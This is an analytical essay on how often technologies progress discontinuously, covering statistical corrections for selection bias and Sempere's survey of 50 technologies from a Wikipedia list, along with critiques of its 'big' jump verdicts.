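King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe how to do this for wars. Their data cover pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations were at war. Suppose a researcher keeps all the wars and draws another 1,042 observations at random from the 302,772 at peace. Half of the sample is now at war. But each war was about 291 times likelier to enter the sample, so the formula gives:

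p = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 291 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34%

This is the true share. Even an extremely skewed sample can give the right answer if the researcher knows how skewed it is. Here the researcher chose r, but in the AI Impacts collection, r depended on who happened to answer a Facebook question and what they remembered.

King and Zeng mainly want to know how the chance of an event depends on circumstances. They use logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as a constant plus an effect for each circumstance. If selection depends only on the outcome, it distorts the constant and leaves the effects alone. The correction is to subtract this from the constant:

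ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is the share of events in the population (p) and ȳ is the share in the sample (q), and the expression equals ln r. So the correction requires the population share, which is missing for technologies.

Their other method, weighting, also requires knowing τ, the share of events in the whole population. Each event gets a weight of τ ÷ ȳ and each non-event a weight of (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the share of events in the sample. If we knew that 10% of all trends were discontinuous, each discontinuous trend in the collection would count as 0.31 of a trend and each continuous one as 1.32. The weights would help show which circumstances go with jumps, but they couldn't be used to estimate the 10%, which has to be known before they can be calculated.

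Both methods also assume that the researcher collected each group completely or at random. AI Impacts did neither, so even an exact value for p would not justify using either method on its collection.

A researcher who knows something about the population share, but not its exact value, can still get a range for the result. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, develop methods for this and warn that guessing a value can bias the result. The equivalent here would be a range for r. Someone confident that r lies between 3 and 10 could say that p is between 4% and 14%, still ignoring sampling error and missed jumps. They would need a reason for choosing those limits on r.

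### Comparisons within the sample

Some comparisons don't require knowing r. Suppose 20% of product features jump and 5% of other metrics do. The odds of a jump are 20 to 80 and 5 to 95, so they are 4.75 times as high for product features. If researchers are five times as likely to pick up a trend of either type when it has a jump, the shares in their sample rise to about 56% and 21%. This multiplies both odds by five, so their ratio is still 4.75. Researchers could in principle use the collection to tell whether one type of metric is jumpier than another, but not how often either type jumps.

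This works only if the selection favours jumps equally in both types. King and Zeng illustrate the danger with a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients also differ in having sought care and found the right specialist, so the comparison confuses the causes of cancer with the causes of going to a doctor. One solution is to draw the comparison group from people who took the same cancer test and were healthy, though the results then apply only to people who take the test.

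The 18 trends in which AI Impacts found no discontinuity are much like those healthy patients, since most presumably entered the collection because somebody suspected a jump. They make a reasonable comparison group for the trends that did jump, but the conclusions apply to trends that people suspect of jumping.

### The overlap of two lists

Another approach is to estimate how many jumps the search missed. Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The same arithmetic works for lists. If one list has n₁ jumps, a second has n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is:

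N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

For example, suppose the first list has 10 jumps and the second has 12, with 4 on both. The first list contains a third of the second list's jumps, so it probably contains about a third of all jumps, which gives an estimated total of 30. When the overlap is small, one more or one fewer shared jump changes the estimate a lot. With 3 shared jumps, it would be 40, and with 5, it would be 24.

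The lists must be independent, meaning that a jump's presence on one doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. Lists of technologies will rarely meet this condition, because almost anyone would think of famous jumps such as the atomic bomb. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The compilers must also use the same definition of a jump and the same unit, or they will disagree about what counts as a match. AI Impacts measured trends and Sempere judged whole technologies, so their results can't go directly into the formula.

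Even with a reliable total, calculating a frequency requires a defined population from which both lists are drawn, since thirty jumps among 100 technologies is a very different rate from thirty among 10,000. If such a population existed, the overlap would also help to determine r, because the researchers could compare the share of jumps their search found with the share of continuous technologies it picked up.

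### What the selected cases can show

A single verified jump is enough to show that technology sometimes jumps, regardless of how researchers selected it. Each of the ten events on Grace's list shows this, as does each of another five that produced robust discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years.

Selected cases are also useful for working out how jumps happen. Geddes thinks studies of such cases are ideal for this, for suggesting causes, and for finding cases that existing theories can't explain. The history of the first transatlantic flight, for example, shows why the range of aircraft mattered so much.

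Testing a suggested cause requires cases without the outcome. The sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign military threats helped cause them. Geddes checked this against Latin American countries that seemed to have the social conditions Skocpol thought necessary. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the following twenty years, two revolutions without a recent defeat, and only one case that fitted the theory, Bolivia's 1952 revolution. She admits that her measure of threat was crude and that she didn't choose the countries at random.

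*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, discusses why the bias matters even to researchers who don't want to generalise beyond their own cases.

New physics can give a technology an enormous advantage over what came before without making it jump. Nuclear weapons had such an advantage and did jump, but Richard Korzekwa, the director of AI Impacts, points out that the laser had at least as large an advantage over other light sources, and the first laser was still not very useful. He thinks the difference was the cost of trying again. The Hiroshima bomb used something like a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its builders had a strong incentive to make the first one work, while laser researchers could build a poor version cheaply and then improve it. This is only one comparison and may be wrong, but someone who looked only at technologies that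 had jumped would not think to make it.

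## An independent survey: fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

In 2020, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and asked whether each had ever progressed discontinuously. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He thought 12 of the 50 (24%) had made "big" jumps.

The list was useful because Wikipedia's editors most likely weren't thinking about jumps when they chose the technologies. A technology that jumped should therefore be about as likely to appear on the list as one that didn't, so r, the selection factor that nobody could determine for the AI Impacts collection, should be close to 1. If it is, the share of listed technologies that jumped is a fair estimate of the share among technologies in general. Sempere could not have made this estimate from his earlier work on ships and journeys around the world, because he had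 gone looking for jumps there.

### How Sempere judged the technologies

Sempere read briefly about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and then judged whether there had been a jump, which event had caused it and how big it was. Unlike AI Impacts, he set no numerical thresholds, so his labels "big", "medium" and "small" are subjective.

Sempere also kept technologies without good data, because he wanted a starting estimate for all discontinuities, including those that nobody had measured. He mentions Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. A researcher who counts only measurable jumps may end up learning how often jumps leave good records, not how often they happen. Keeping the whole list meant accepting much cruder measurements than those of AI Impacts.

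Sempere (2020) first tried a more systematic approach. *Added techprior database* left room for 17 dates per technology, on a scale he adapted from NASA's technology readiness levels, which rate how close a technology is to practical use. The scale ran from the earliest mention, through the first prototype, to the years when the technology became available, decent, "pretty good", "really good" and widespread. He decided that the exercise probably hadn't been worth the effort. Many of the dates were missing, and the scale required an absolute rating, but he could usually only compare an old device with today's versions.

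The dates still show that he can't have judged jumps only by how quickly a technology matured. By his reckoning, radar was available in 1935 and "really good" by 1941, and he gave it a "big" jump. Photography took from 1839 to 1963 to make the same progress, and he thinks it probably never jumped. But the portable gas stove went from its first mention in 1929 to "pretty good" in 1934, and he gave it no jump either. Presumably he also considered how much better a technology was than what came before.

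### The verdicts

The full tally is as follows:

| Verdict | "Big" | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| Maybe | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Probably not | – | – | – | 18 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 11 | 50 |

These are the 12 technologies with "big" jumps. The events come from Sempere's remarks, and the years from a later version of his database:

| Technology | Event | Year |
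|---|---|---|
| Printing | Gutenberg's press | 1450 |
| Petroleum | The industry took off, after a long history of minor uses | 1850 |
| Aluminium | The Bayer and Hall–Héroult processes made it cheap | 1886 |
| Rockets | Hale's spinning rockets, the de Laval nozzle, and plausibly the German V2 | 1888 |
| Aviation | The Wright brothers' work | 1902 |
| Automobile | Ford's faster production | 1913 |
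| Radar | Extremely fast development in wartime | 1934 |
| Nuclear weapons | The first atomic bomb, and later the hydrogen bomb | 1945 |
| Radio | Perhaps Marconi's commercial success, then a fall in price when transistors replaced vacuum tubes | 1957 |
| Spaceflight | The start of the space race | 1957 |
| Transistor (a "maybe") | The MOSFET, the type of transistor behind modern chips | 1957 |
| Polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying DNA | The invention itself | 1984 |

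Some of these fit the definition of a discontinuity better than others. One could in principle plot the price of aluminium or the speed of car production, and a sudden improvement would stand out from the earlier trend. The petroleum entry describes a boom in use rather than a jump in performance, and such a boom can begin gradually. The spaceflight entry describes the start of a race, which may suddenly increase effort without suddenly improving results.

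PCR has a different problem. Sempere writes that it "*is* the discontinuity", but AI Impacts would not count an invention's first appearance as a jump. PCR could still count as a jump in some older metric, such as the cost of copying a piece of DNA, though Sempere didn't look for one. He marks three of the 12 "big" jumps (nuclear weapons, spaceflight and PCR) as coming at the very beginning of the technology. Leaving out all three would lower the rate to 18%, but nuclear weapons should stay in because they were thousands of years ahead of the trend for older explosives.

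### Glass, bicycles and bladed weapons

Three of the other entries show how much judgement the labels involved.

Sempere judged that glass had a "medium" jump in the cost and speed of production. His evidence is a bottle-blowing machine from 1905. With two men per 12-hour shift, it could make 17,280 bottles in 24 hours, while a workshop team of six men and boys made 2,880 in a day. The machine cut the cost of making a gross (144 bottles) from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents, which made bottles 15 to 18 times cheaper to produce.

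The fifteenfold drop in cost is huge, but its size in years of progress depends on how fast costs had been falling before. At 1% a year, it would equal about 270 years, which AI Impacts would call large. At 3% a year, it would equal about 90 years, which AI Impacts would call moderate. Sempere didn't look up the earlier rate. He also doesn't explain why he calls cheaper glass a "medium" jump and cheaper aluminium a "big" one, and he gives no prices for aluminium.

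Cycling is one of the "small" jumps. Sempere places the jump at the invention of the dandy horse, a two-wheeler without pedals that the rider pushed along with his feet. He reasons that the machine let people go much faster and that somebody could have invented it much earlier. According to IEEE Spectrum, Karl Drais first demonstrated it in Mannheim in June 1817 and covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour. A good runner can match that, so any jump was in how far an ordinary person could travel without getting tired.

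People disagree about whether the bicycle was overdue. The IEEE Spectrum article treats it as the best example of an invention held back by circumstances and a failure of imagination. But Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* attributes the delay mostly to materials, manufacturing techniques and the size of the market, which would mean the bicycle arrived roughly when it could. Even if it was overdue, that alone wouldn't make it discontinuous, since AI Impacts' formula doesn't factor in how late an invention arrives.

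For bladed weapons, Sempere wrote "probably not", but added that the Spanish tercios probably were discontinuous. The tercios were infantry formations that combined pikes with firearms, so he may have been thinking of a jump in tactics, not in blades. He also admits that he knows little about the field. He thinks the internal combustion engine probably didn't jump either, unless one counts the jet engine. Seven of his 18 negative entries name some event that could have been a jump, and these seven are hard to distinguish from the weaker "maybes".

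### Where the jumps came from

Sempere's remarks also name causes for many of the jumps. He gives these entry by entry in the database, but they can be grouped roughly like this:

| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unusually capable pioneers | The Wright brothers, Marconi, perhaps Les Paul in multitrack recording |
| War, or rivalry between states | Radar, the V2, the space race, submarines |
| Mechanised production | Glass bottles, candles, Ford's cars |
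| A new physical or chemical process | Aluminium refining, Bessemer steel for railways, the de Laval nozzle |
| An old technique applied to an easier problem | Printing with the Latin alphabet |
| A decision to deal with a neglected problem | Sanitation from the 1850s |
| An idea that was overdue | The dandy horse |
| Reaching a limit | The one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break if its users follow the rules |

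The Wright brothers are the clearest example of the first cause. They tested kites and gliders from 1900 to 1902. Their first glider produced only about half the lift they expected, and the second did even worse. So they built a wind tunnel, tested 200 wing designs in it, and found mistakes in their earlier calculations. Their third glider flew hundreds of times in 1902, which is presumably why Sempere dates the jump to that year, although their first powered flight came in 1903.

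Printers in East Asia had movable type before Gutenberg, but a set for Chinese characters could require more than 200,000 pieces. Carving whole pages into wood was no cheaper than paying a copyist for only a few copies. The Latin alphabet has only a few dozen letters. Sempere calls this a "hardware overhang", by which he means that people had developed the technique for a harder problem, so it was very powerful when somebody applied it to an easier one. On this account, Gutenberg's press was a jump for Europe partly because its alphabet was easier to print.

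The new processes produced some of the largest improvements in the database. According to Sempere, the de Laval nozzle raised rocket efficiency from 2% to 64%. Hale made a much smaller change to rockets by making them spin in flight, which improved their accuracy.

These explanations are plausible, but Sempere didn't test them. Telephones, motorcycles and oscilloscopes also existed during the Second World War, and he thinks none of them jumped. Wartime bans stopped work on television, and it went faster after the war. A test of whether war causes jumps would have to compare the wartime money and attention given to technologies that jumped and to those that didn't. This comparison is possible because the list includes both kinds.

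### Rates from 22% to 64%

The same 50 verdicts support very different rates:

| What counts as a jump | Technologies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Big" jumps with a "yes" | 11 | 22% |
| All "big" jumps | 12 | 24% |
| Every "yes" | 19 | 38% |
| Every "yes" and "maybe" | 32 | 64% |

The 64% figure isn't a firm upper limit, because also counting the seven negative entries for which Sempere named a possible jump would raise it to 78%. But "discontinuity" would then cover almost any change.

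The 24% depends very little on the doubtful cases, because the transistor is the only "maybe" among the "big" jumps. It depends more on the line between "medium" and "big", which Sempere never defined. Another careful reader could easily classify three technologies differently. Moving three from "medium" to "big" would raise the rate to 30%, and moving three from "big" to "medium" would lower it to 18%.

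His verdicts and sizes are also suspiciously closely related. Eleven of the 19 clear jumps were "big", compared with one of the 13 doubtful ones. Some relationship is natural because big jumps are easier to recognise, but he may sometimes have written "small" when he meant that he wasn't sure. For robotics he wrote "maybe" and "small", explaining that the 18th to 21st centuries saw more progress than all earlier history. That would be a lot of progress, and the doubt is about whether any of it was sudden.

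The best starting estimate is about 24% for a forecaster who cares only about dramatic jumps, and about 38% for one who cares about any clear jump. Counting every doubtful case as a jump gives 64%, but it is hard to think of a use for that figure.

### Sampling error

A sample of 50 is small. Even if Sempere judged every technology correctly, another 50 technologies from the same population would probably contain a different number of "big" jumps. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a share, finds all the true rates under which a count of 12 wouldn't be very surprising. The formula is:

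(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share in the sample (0.24), n is the size of the sample (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives:

(0.278 ± 0.124) ÷ 1.077 ≈ 14% to 37%

A true rate of 14% would give an average of seven "big" jumps in 50 technologies, and 12 would be near the top of the range that chance would plausibly produce. A true rate of 37% would give an average of 18 or 19, and 12 would be near the bottom of the range.

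The interval reflects only sampling error. It is calculated as if the 50 technologies were a random sample from some larger population and Sempere had classified each one correctly, and neither assumption is quite true.

### The list as a sample

The list's most important weakness is probably that a technology must be notable before anybody writes an article about its history. Technologies that changed the world are more likely to have such articles than those that improved a little and then disappeared. If jumps help technologies become notable, the list contains too many technologies with jumps and the estimated rate is too high. This could happen even if the editors weren't thinking about discontinuities. Under the formula from the previous section, the true share would be 17% instead of 24% if a technology with a "big" jump was one and a half times as likely to be on the list as one without,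 and 14% if it was twice as likely.

Sempere recognises some of this, saying that the editors may have suffered from availability bias (thinking first of whatever comes easily to mind) and that the list may favour the English-speaking world. He thinks it is probably only "mildly imperfect" and still good enough. That seems reasonable for a rough estimate, since the selection must be far weaker than in a search for jumps, but even mild selection matters when the estimate is 24%.

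Old and non-European technologies may have had the opposite effect, making the rate too low because jumps were missed. In his remarks on wind power, Sempere notes a bias against old technologies with unclear descriptions. If a windmill builder in medieval Persia made a great advance and nobody wrote down how much better his mill was, Sempere would have had no way to notice.

The entries also vary widely in scope. The list includes both candle making and robotics, and Sempere thinks even candles are too broad a category, hardly narrower than all the ways of getting light from a flame. "Rockets" covers both fire arrows and the vehicles that carry people into space. A broad field contains many technologies, any of which could have a jump, so including broad entries should raise the rate of jumps above the rate for a single technology. Sempere later sorted the list by breadth in *Techprior database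 broad vs specific categories*.

Two of the entries had little or no chance to jump. Perpetual motion machines can't work, so they could never have progressed. Nanotechnology, in Sempere's view, "hasn't even gotten started", and it may still jump. Including these two makes the rate slightly too low. Without perpetual motion the share is 12 in 49, and without either it is 12 in 48, or 25%.

Finally, some of the entries overlap. Rockets and spaceflight are listed separately, as are the automobile, the diesel car, the motorcycle and the internal combustion engine. Radio and the transistor are also separate entries, although transistors caused the fall in the price of radios. Merging rockets with spaceflight and radio with the transistor leaves 10 of 48 technologies with a "big" jump, or 21%. Also merging the four engine and vehicle entries, of which only the automobile had a "big" jump, makes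 it 10 of 45, or 22%. Some overlaps therefore raise the rate a little and others lower it. Because of the overlaps, the list also contains less information than 50 unrelated technologies would, so the true sampling interval should be wider than 14% to 37%.

The rate is more likely to be too high than too low. Correcting for notability could lower it by several percentage points, while removing the impossible technologies would raise it by only one. The effect of missing old jumps is much harder to guess.

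### Errors of judgement

Sempere mainly worried that his interest in discontinuities would make him see too many of them. Even a few such false alarms can matter a lot, because most technologies don't have a "big" jump and each of these is a chance to make the mistake. Suppose that only 8 of the 50 technologies really had a "big" jump, and that Sempere spotted all 8 but also wrongly counted 4 of the other 42. He would report a rate of 24% when the true rate was 16%, despite being wrong about fewer than a tenth of the technologies without a "big" jump.

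He could also have missed some. If 16 technologies had "big" jumps and he missed a quarter of them, he would again report 12, and the true rate would be 32%. More generally, if f is the share of technologies without a "big" jump that he wrongly gave one, and m is the share of real ones he missed, then:

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

If f were 10% and m were 20%, the true rate would be 20%. But nobody knows f or m, and the verdicts alone aren't enough to work them out, for much the same reason that r couldn't be worked out from the AI Impacts collection.

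Sempere may have missed some jumps. In his database, he says that he is unfamiliar with or especially unsure about chromatography, bladed weapons, oscilloscopes and automation. He gave the first three a "probably not" and automation a "maybe", although he added that any of several advances in chromatography and in oscilloscopes could have been a jump. He seems to have assumed that there was no jump when he didn't know enough to identify one. Four fields are too few to prove this, but it would lower the rate and partly offset the effect of his enthusiasm for discontinuities.

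Sempere found it hard to rate military technology and cryptography on an absolute scale. More reading wouldn't solve this problem, because how good a rocket or a code is depends on what the enemy can do. The same cipher can suddenly become worse if somebody learns to break it.

He suggests pooling many people's assessments to dilute his own bias, as a project on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 had done. Pooling would cancel out some individual mistakes, but not mistakes the judges share. If they all relied on the same Wikipedia articles, which often present a technology's history as a series of inventors and firsts, they would probably all see sudden jumps where progress was gradual.

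## Second opinions on the survey's judgements

Sempere's 24% is based on his own judgements of all 50 technologies, and someone else might have judged them differently. No one has repeated the whole survey, but AI Impacts had already measured some of the same technologies, and several readers disputed individual entries.

### The overlap with AI Impacts

A researcher from AI Impacts compared Sempere's list with the group's own work and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had called seven of them plausibly "big" and the eighth a "maybe" with a "medium" jump. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of the eight, all large and robust. All three were among the seven plausibly "big" jumps, or 43% of them.

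Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. Wilson's method, which gave 14% to 37% for the survey as a whole, gives about 16% to 75% for three out of seven. If a third of all "big" jumps would hold up, three or more out of seven would do so 43% of the time. If only a tenth would, this would happen less than 3% of the time. So the overlap is decent evidence against nearly all of Sempere's "big" jumps being mistakes, but it is too small to show whether a third or two thirds of them would hold up.

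Sempere made a similar calculation with all eight technologies. If each had a 32% chance of a large, robust jump, the chance of exactly two such jumps would be 28% and the chance of exactly three would be 27%. He took this as a sign that his estimate was roughly right. That is fair, but three out of eight is compatible with a wide range of rates, from about 14% to 69%.

The researcher did not name the three technologies, but one can guess them from the ten events that Grace lists as large and robust. The events that most clearly belong to Sempere's "big" technologies are nuclear weapons, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental ballistic missile. If these are the three, AI Impacts and Sempere agree on the event only for nuclear weapons. For aviation, Sempere had the Wright brothers in mind, not the flight of 1919, and his remarks on rockets don't mention the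 missile of 1957. The overlap would then confirm that aviation and rocketry had a jump at some point, but not that Sempere had identified it.

### From "big" to large and robust

Sempere converted the 24% into AI Impacts' terms by assuming that a third of his "big" jumps would still count, which gives 4 technologies in 50, or 8%. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 50 is about 3% to 19%, but this is too narrow because it treats the assumed third as if it were data.

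The overlap can replace the assumption:

24% × 3/7 ≈ 10%

Multiplying 24% by the two ends of the interval for the survival rate gives a range of 4% to 18%, before allowing for sampling error in the 24%.

The range can also be worked out by counting. AI Impacts had measured seven of the 12 "big" technologies and confirmed a large and robust jump in three. If none of the five it had not measured has one, the total is 3 in 50, or 6%. If all five do, the total is 8 in 50, or 16%. This assumes that AI Impacts was right about the seven and that none of the 38 technologies without a "big" label had such a jump. AI Impacts had looked at only one of those 38, the "maybe", and found no discontinuity in it.

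The five unmeasured technologies are probably weaker candidates than the seven that were measured. AI Impacts generally investigated technologies because somebody suspected a jump and data were available, so the share of the other five that really jumped may be lower than three sevenths. If so, the true figure would be nearer to 6% than to 16%.

Sempere has an objection that would raise the estimate again. He thinks counting only "robust" jumps excludes too many that probably happened but left poor or ambiguous records. His example is the fall in the price of books after the European printing press, which AI Impacts does not count as large and robust.

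Printing is presumably one of the seven, because AI Impacts studied book production. If so, it is one of the four that failed. AI Impacts found five jumps of more than ten years in the number of books produced between the years 600 and 1800, including four of more than a hundred years, but Grace considers the data too sparse to trust. Counting printing anyway would mean that four of the seven pass, and would raise the estimate from 10% to 14%.

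Sparse data can hide a real jump, as Sempere says, but it can also create a false one. A strict test excludes real jumps with poor data as well as false ones, and Sempere gives no reason to think that nearly all the jumps it excludes are real. He concludes that the rate is between 8% and 24%, depending on how much one trusts the test. The 8% figure is the right one to compare with AI Impacts' results, while 24% suits a reader who wants to include undocumented jumps and is willing to rely on Sempere's judgement to find them.

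### A review of the twelve "big" jumps

The most detailed criticism of the entries came a year later, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He had taken part in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2021), a debate about how suddenly AI might progress in which participants kept mentioning a 5% chance of a discontinuity. Sempere's base rate was much higher, so he posted his whole table in the comments, and Shah replied with a view on each of the 12 "big" jumps.

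Shah thought that 24% was "pretty reasonable" as the chance that a field has a big discontinuity at some point, though he would go much lower for the specific question about AI. He also warned that he knew very little about most of the technologies and hadn't even read the Wikipedia pages for most of them. His responses were roughly these:

| Technology | Shah's response |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A jump, which came from new physics but took a huge effort |
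| Printing | A jump |
| Rockets | Sounds like a jump, but he would like to see numbers |
| Aluminium | Probably a jump |
| Spaceflight | A jump from nothing to something, unless Sempere only meant that spending rose |
| Aviation | A jump from nothing to something, with little effect on things people cared about |
| PCR | Apparently the same kind of jump as aviation |
| Automobile | Unsurprising, since hardly anyone had yet tried to make cars faster to produce |
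| Petroleum | Unclear what jumped, apart from the amount people used |
| Radar | More effort brought more progress |
| Radio | Very fast progress through frequent innovations |
| Transistor | Doesn't sound like a jump |

Shah was testing a theory he calls the "continuous view", which predicts smooth progress on a metric that many people are already working hard to improve, because they will have found the easy improvements. A jump in something that few people were working on doesn't contradict the theory. Shah can therefore call Ford's faster production unsurprising without denying that it was a jump, so the automobile should stay in a count of jumps. He does, however, give reasons to doubt the last four entries in the table themselves.

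#### Petroleum

Shah asks which metric is supposed to have jumped. If it was petroleum use, he would expect such a jump whenever a better technology replaces a worse one. Nobody had been trying to maximise petroleum use, so there was no reason for it to grow smoothly. People did care about heating their homes and travelling long distances, and he would want to know whether measures of these had jumped.

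AI Impacts similarly limits its claim that jumps are rare to "natural and desirable metrics". Sempere's petroleum entry describes a boom in use rather than a jump in such a metric. The petroleum industry may well have caused a jump in some useful metric, perhaps the price of lighting, but the survey gives no evidence of one, so this is the easiest of the four entries to drop.

#### Radar

Shah says he would need more details about radar's rapid wartime development, but that it fits the continuous view well, since one of that view's main predictions is that more effort brings more progress.

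Sempere doesn't dispute that there was a series of improved radars, but he says that massive state funding of parallel projects made progress fast enough to count as a discontinuity. The funding doesn't disqualify radar under AI Impacts' definition, which depends only on how far ahead of the old trend an advance was. One commenter on Sempere's survey recalls that several of AI Impacts' own discontinuities came from sudden increases in investment. Nuclear weapons were partly such a case, and nobody proposes removing them from AI Impacts' list.

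The series of improvements is a bigger problem for Sempere. Suppose some measure of radar had been improving by 1 unit a year, then improved by 5 units a year for five years of war. If there are data for every year, each new radar is worth 5 years of progress and comes 4 years early, which is too little for AI Impacts to record. If there are data only from the start and end of the war, the gain of 25 units comes 20 years early and counts as a moderate discontinuity. Wartime radar could therefore be a jump or just a change of pace, depending on how detailed the data are. Sempere had no such data, so his entry establishes only that radar progressed fast.

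#### Radio

Sempere thought radio may have jumped twice, when Marconi succeeded and when transistors lowered prices. Shah looked at AI Impacts' data and saw very fast progress driven by frequent innovations, with no single big step.

AI Impacts found that its metrics for telecommunications performance likely had no discontinuities. According to a note from January 2023, its page contains uncorrected errors, but they probably don't affect that conclusion.

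The choice of curve matters here, as it did for ships. Shah says AI Impacts used a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially. For example, a metric might grow by 1% a year in one decade, 2% in the next and 4% in the one after. Someone who expected 1% growth throughout would be surprised by the later progress, but it fits a double exponential exactly. Shah has some sympathy with the criticism that AI Impacts found a line that makes things look smooth, and he says he wouldn't have chosen the curve in advance.

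Performance data also can't rule out Sempere's second jump, in the price of radios, so the evidence against a jump in radio is weaker than the evidence against one in petroleum. But Sempere gives no prices, and a component that keeps getting cheaper can lower a product's price over many years without a sudden fall.

#### The transistor

The transistor is the only "maybe" among the 12 "big" jumps. Sempere had in mind the MOSFET, the type used in modern chips. Shah cites Wikipedia's statement that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than the bipolar junction transistor, which it eventually replaced in most uses. The MOSFET's great advantage was that it could be made very small, but engineers needed decades of work to exploit this. By the 1990s, a MOSFET was a twentieth of the size of a bipolar transistor.

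Sempere accepts that the first MOSFETs were worse in some ways, but points out that they were much better for miniaturisation and that transistors in general were an improvement on vacuum tubes. Neither point shows that the improvement was sudden, because a technology can have far more potential than its predecessor and still overtake it gradually.

Another commenter suggests measuring how many computations a dollar buys, since this is plausibly what people care about. Nordhaus (2007) collected data on this in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He stresses that prices must be compared at constant quality, because a computer that costs the same as last year's but does twice as much is effectively cheaper. According to the commenter, Nordhaus's data show practically the same rate of progress before and after the invention of the MOSFET, which the commenter dates to 1959 (Sempere's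 database has 1957).

This is good evidence against a jump in computing, but less direct evidence about the transistor. A new component takes time to reach the computers that people buy, so a break might not appear in the year the component was invented. Computing was also already improving very fast. Nordhaus reports that early studies found price declines of 15% to 30% a year. At 30% a year, prices fall by 97% in ten years, so a component would have to cut the price of computing to about a thirtieth all at once to count as even a moderate discontinuity. The transistor could have been a huge improvement and still fallen well short of that.

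### Sixteen percent

Dropping petroleum, radar, radio and the transistor from the "big" jumps leaves 8 in 50, or 16%, with a sampling interval of about 8% to 29%. The case for dropping petroleum and the transistor is strongest, and dropping only those two leaves 10 in 50, or 20%.

A stricter reader could also remove spaceflight, since its jump, like radar's, may have been mainly an increase in effort. That would leave 14%. Removing aviation and PCR as well, on the grounds that an invention's first appearance shouldn't count, would leave printing, aluminium, rockets, the automobile and nuclear weapons, or 5 in 50 (10%). This is close to the estimate from the overlap with AI Impacts, but the agreement is partly luck. The shorter list includes printing, which AI Impacts rejects as not robust, and leaves out aviation, where AI Impacts found a clear jump in 1919.

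Shah agrees that printing was a sudden jump, and he suggests a reason for it. He estimates that when the press arrived, Europe was producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year, each taking about half a year of work, for a total of around 25,000 person-years of labour. Presumably far less labour went into finding better ways to make books, so there was plenty left to discover.

Sempere's own explanation for printing was that Europeans applied an old Chinese technique to a simpler alphabet, but he added a note to his comment saying that this was "probably wrong". Another commenter calls it extremely unlikely, because Chinese and European printers almost certainly had no contact. Gutenberg's most important innovation, mass-producing type from a mould with special lead alloys, had no Chinese precedent. Europe also had cheap paper from water-powered mills, which had greatly expanded book production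 even before Gutenberg. The verdict on printing doesn't depend on Sempere's explanation, but his other explanations came from equally brief reading and deserve some of the same doubt.

### A jump the survey may have missed

Another commenter thinks the survey missed a jump in cryptography. Sempere gave this field a "medium" jump for the one-time pad. The commenter would choose the Diffie–Hellman key exchange of 1976, the first published method that let two strangers communicate securely while somebody else monitored everything they sent. Before then, it wasn't clear that this was possible. If this makes cryptography a "big" case, the original rate rises from 24% to 26%, and the reduced rate from 16% to 18%.

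Someone else replied that at least three groups had made this discovery independently. The British intelligence agency GCHQ had made it in secret, and Ralph Merkle had devised a more limited method before Diffie and Hellman. Whitfield Diffie hadn't read Merkle's work and was certain the problem had no solution. But he had heard that Merkle disagreed, so he kept thinking about it until he solved it.

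Independent discoveries of Diffie–Hellman suggest that the idea was almost bound to appear around that time. It could still be a jump, because AI Impacts compares an advance with the past trend, not with what rivals were about to achieve. But cryptography lacks a metric with a trend before 1976, so Diffie–Hellman looks like another first appearance, much like PCR.

The second opinions are seriously biased, as the example shows, because Shah reviewed only the 12 "big" jumps. His review could therefore lower the rate but never raise it. Nobody has reviewed the other 38 technologies in the same way, and cryptography came up only because a reader happened to have thought about it. If a review of the 38 found four missed "big" jumps, about one in ten, they would offset the four removals and bring the rate back to 24%. The 16% is therefore better evidence of how many of Sempere's "big" jumps are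 doubtful than of how many technologies jump.

### Smooth in hindsight

A more basic objection, from a reader of Sempere's survey, is that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress may be "almost completely useless", because somebody with enough hindsight, archives and variables to choose from can make any development look continuous. The Industrial Revolution was continuous in this sense, and so was the coronavirus pandemic, because case numbers followed a smooth curve.

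If cases in the pandemic example double every four days, they go from 100 to about 100,000 in 40 days. Every new count falls exactly on the exponential trend, so AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of zero. But a government that reviews its policy once a month would find over 180 times as many cases at each review as at the one before. The growth would be just as sudden for everyone else even if a few specialists were watching the curve.

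The reader therefore proposes asking whether the effects were discontinuous for other large groups of people, given how quickly those people could notice a change, decide and act. The Aztecs would have been affected in much the same way whether or not European ships had improved smoothly. Another commenter similarly argues that early cars were so poor that they barely affected the horse trade, and that their existence did nothing to soften the change when good cars arrived.

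Sempere replied that he hadn't been trying to explain jumps away. He had counted radar as a jump despite its many intermediate versions, and the Wright brothers' plane despite the series of designs that led to it. He noted that radar had also disrupted the Germans' decisions, since their submarines became much less effective after the Allies deployed it. He thought the criticism might apply to parts of AI Impacts' work, which doesn't treat printing as a large and robust jump.

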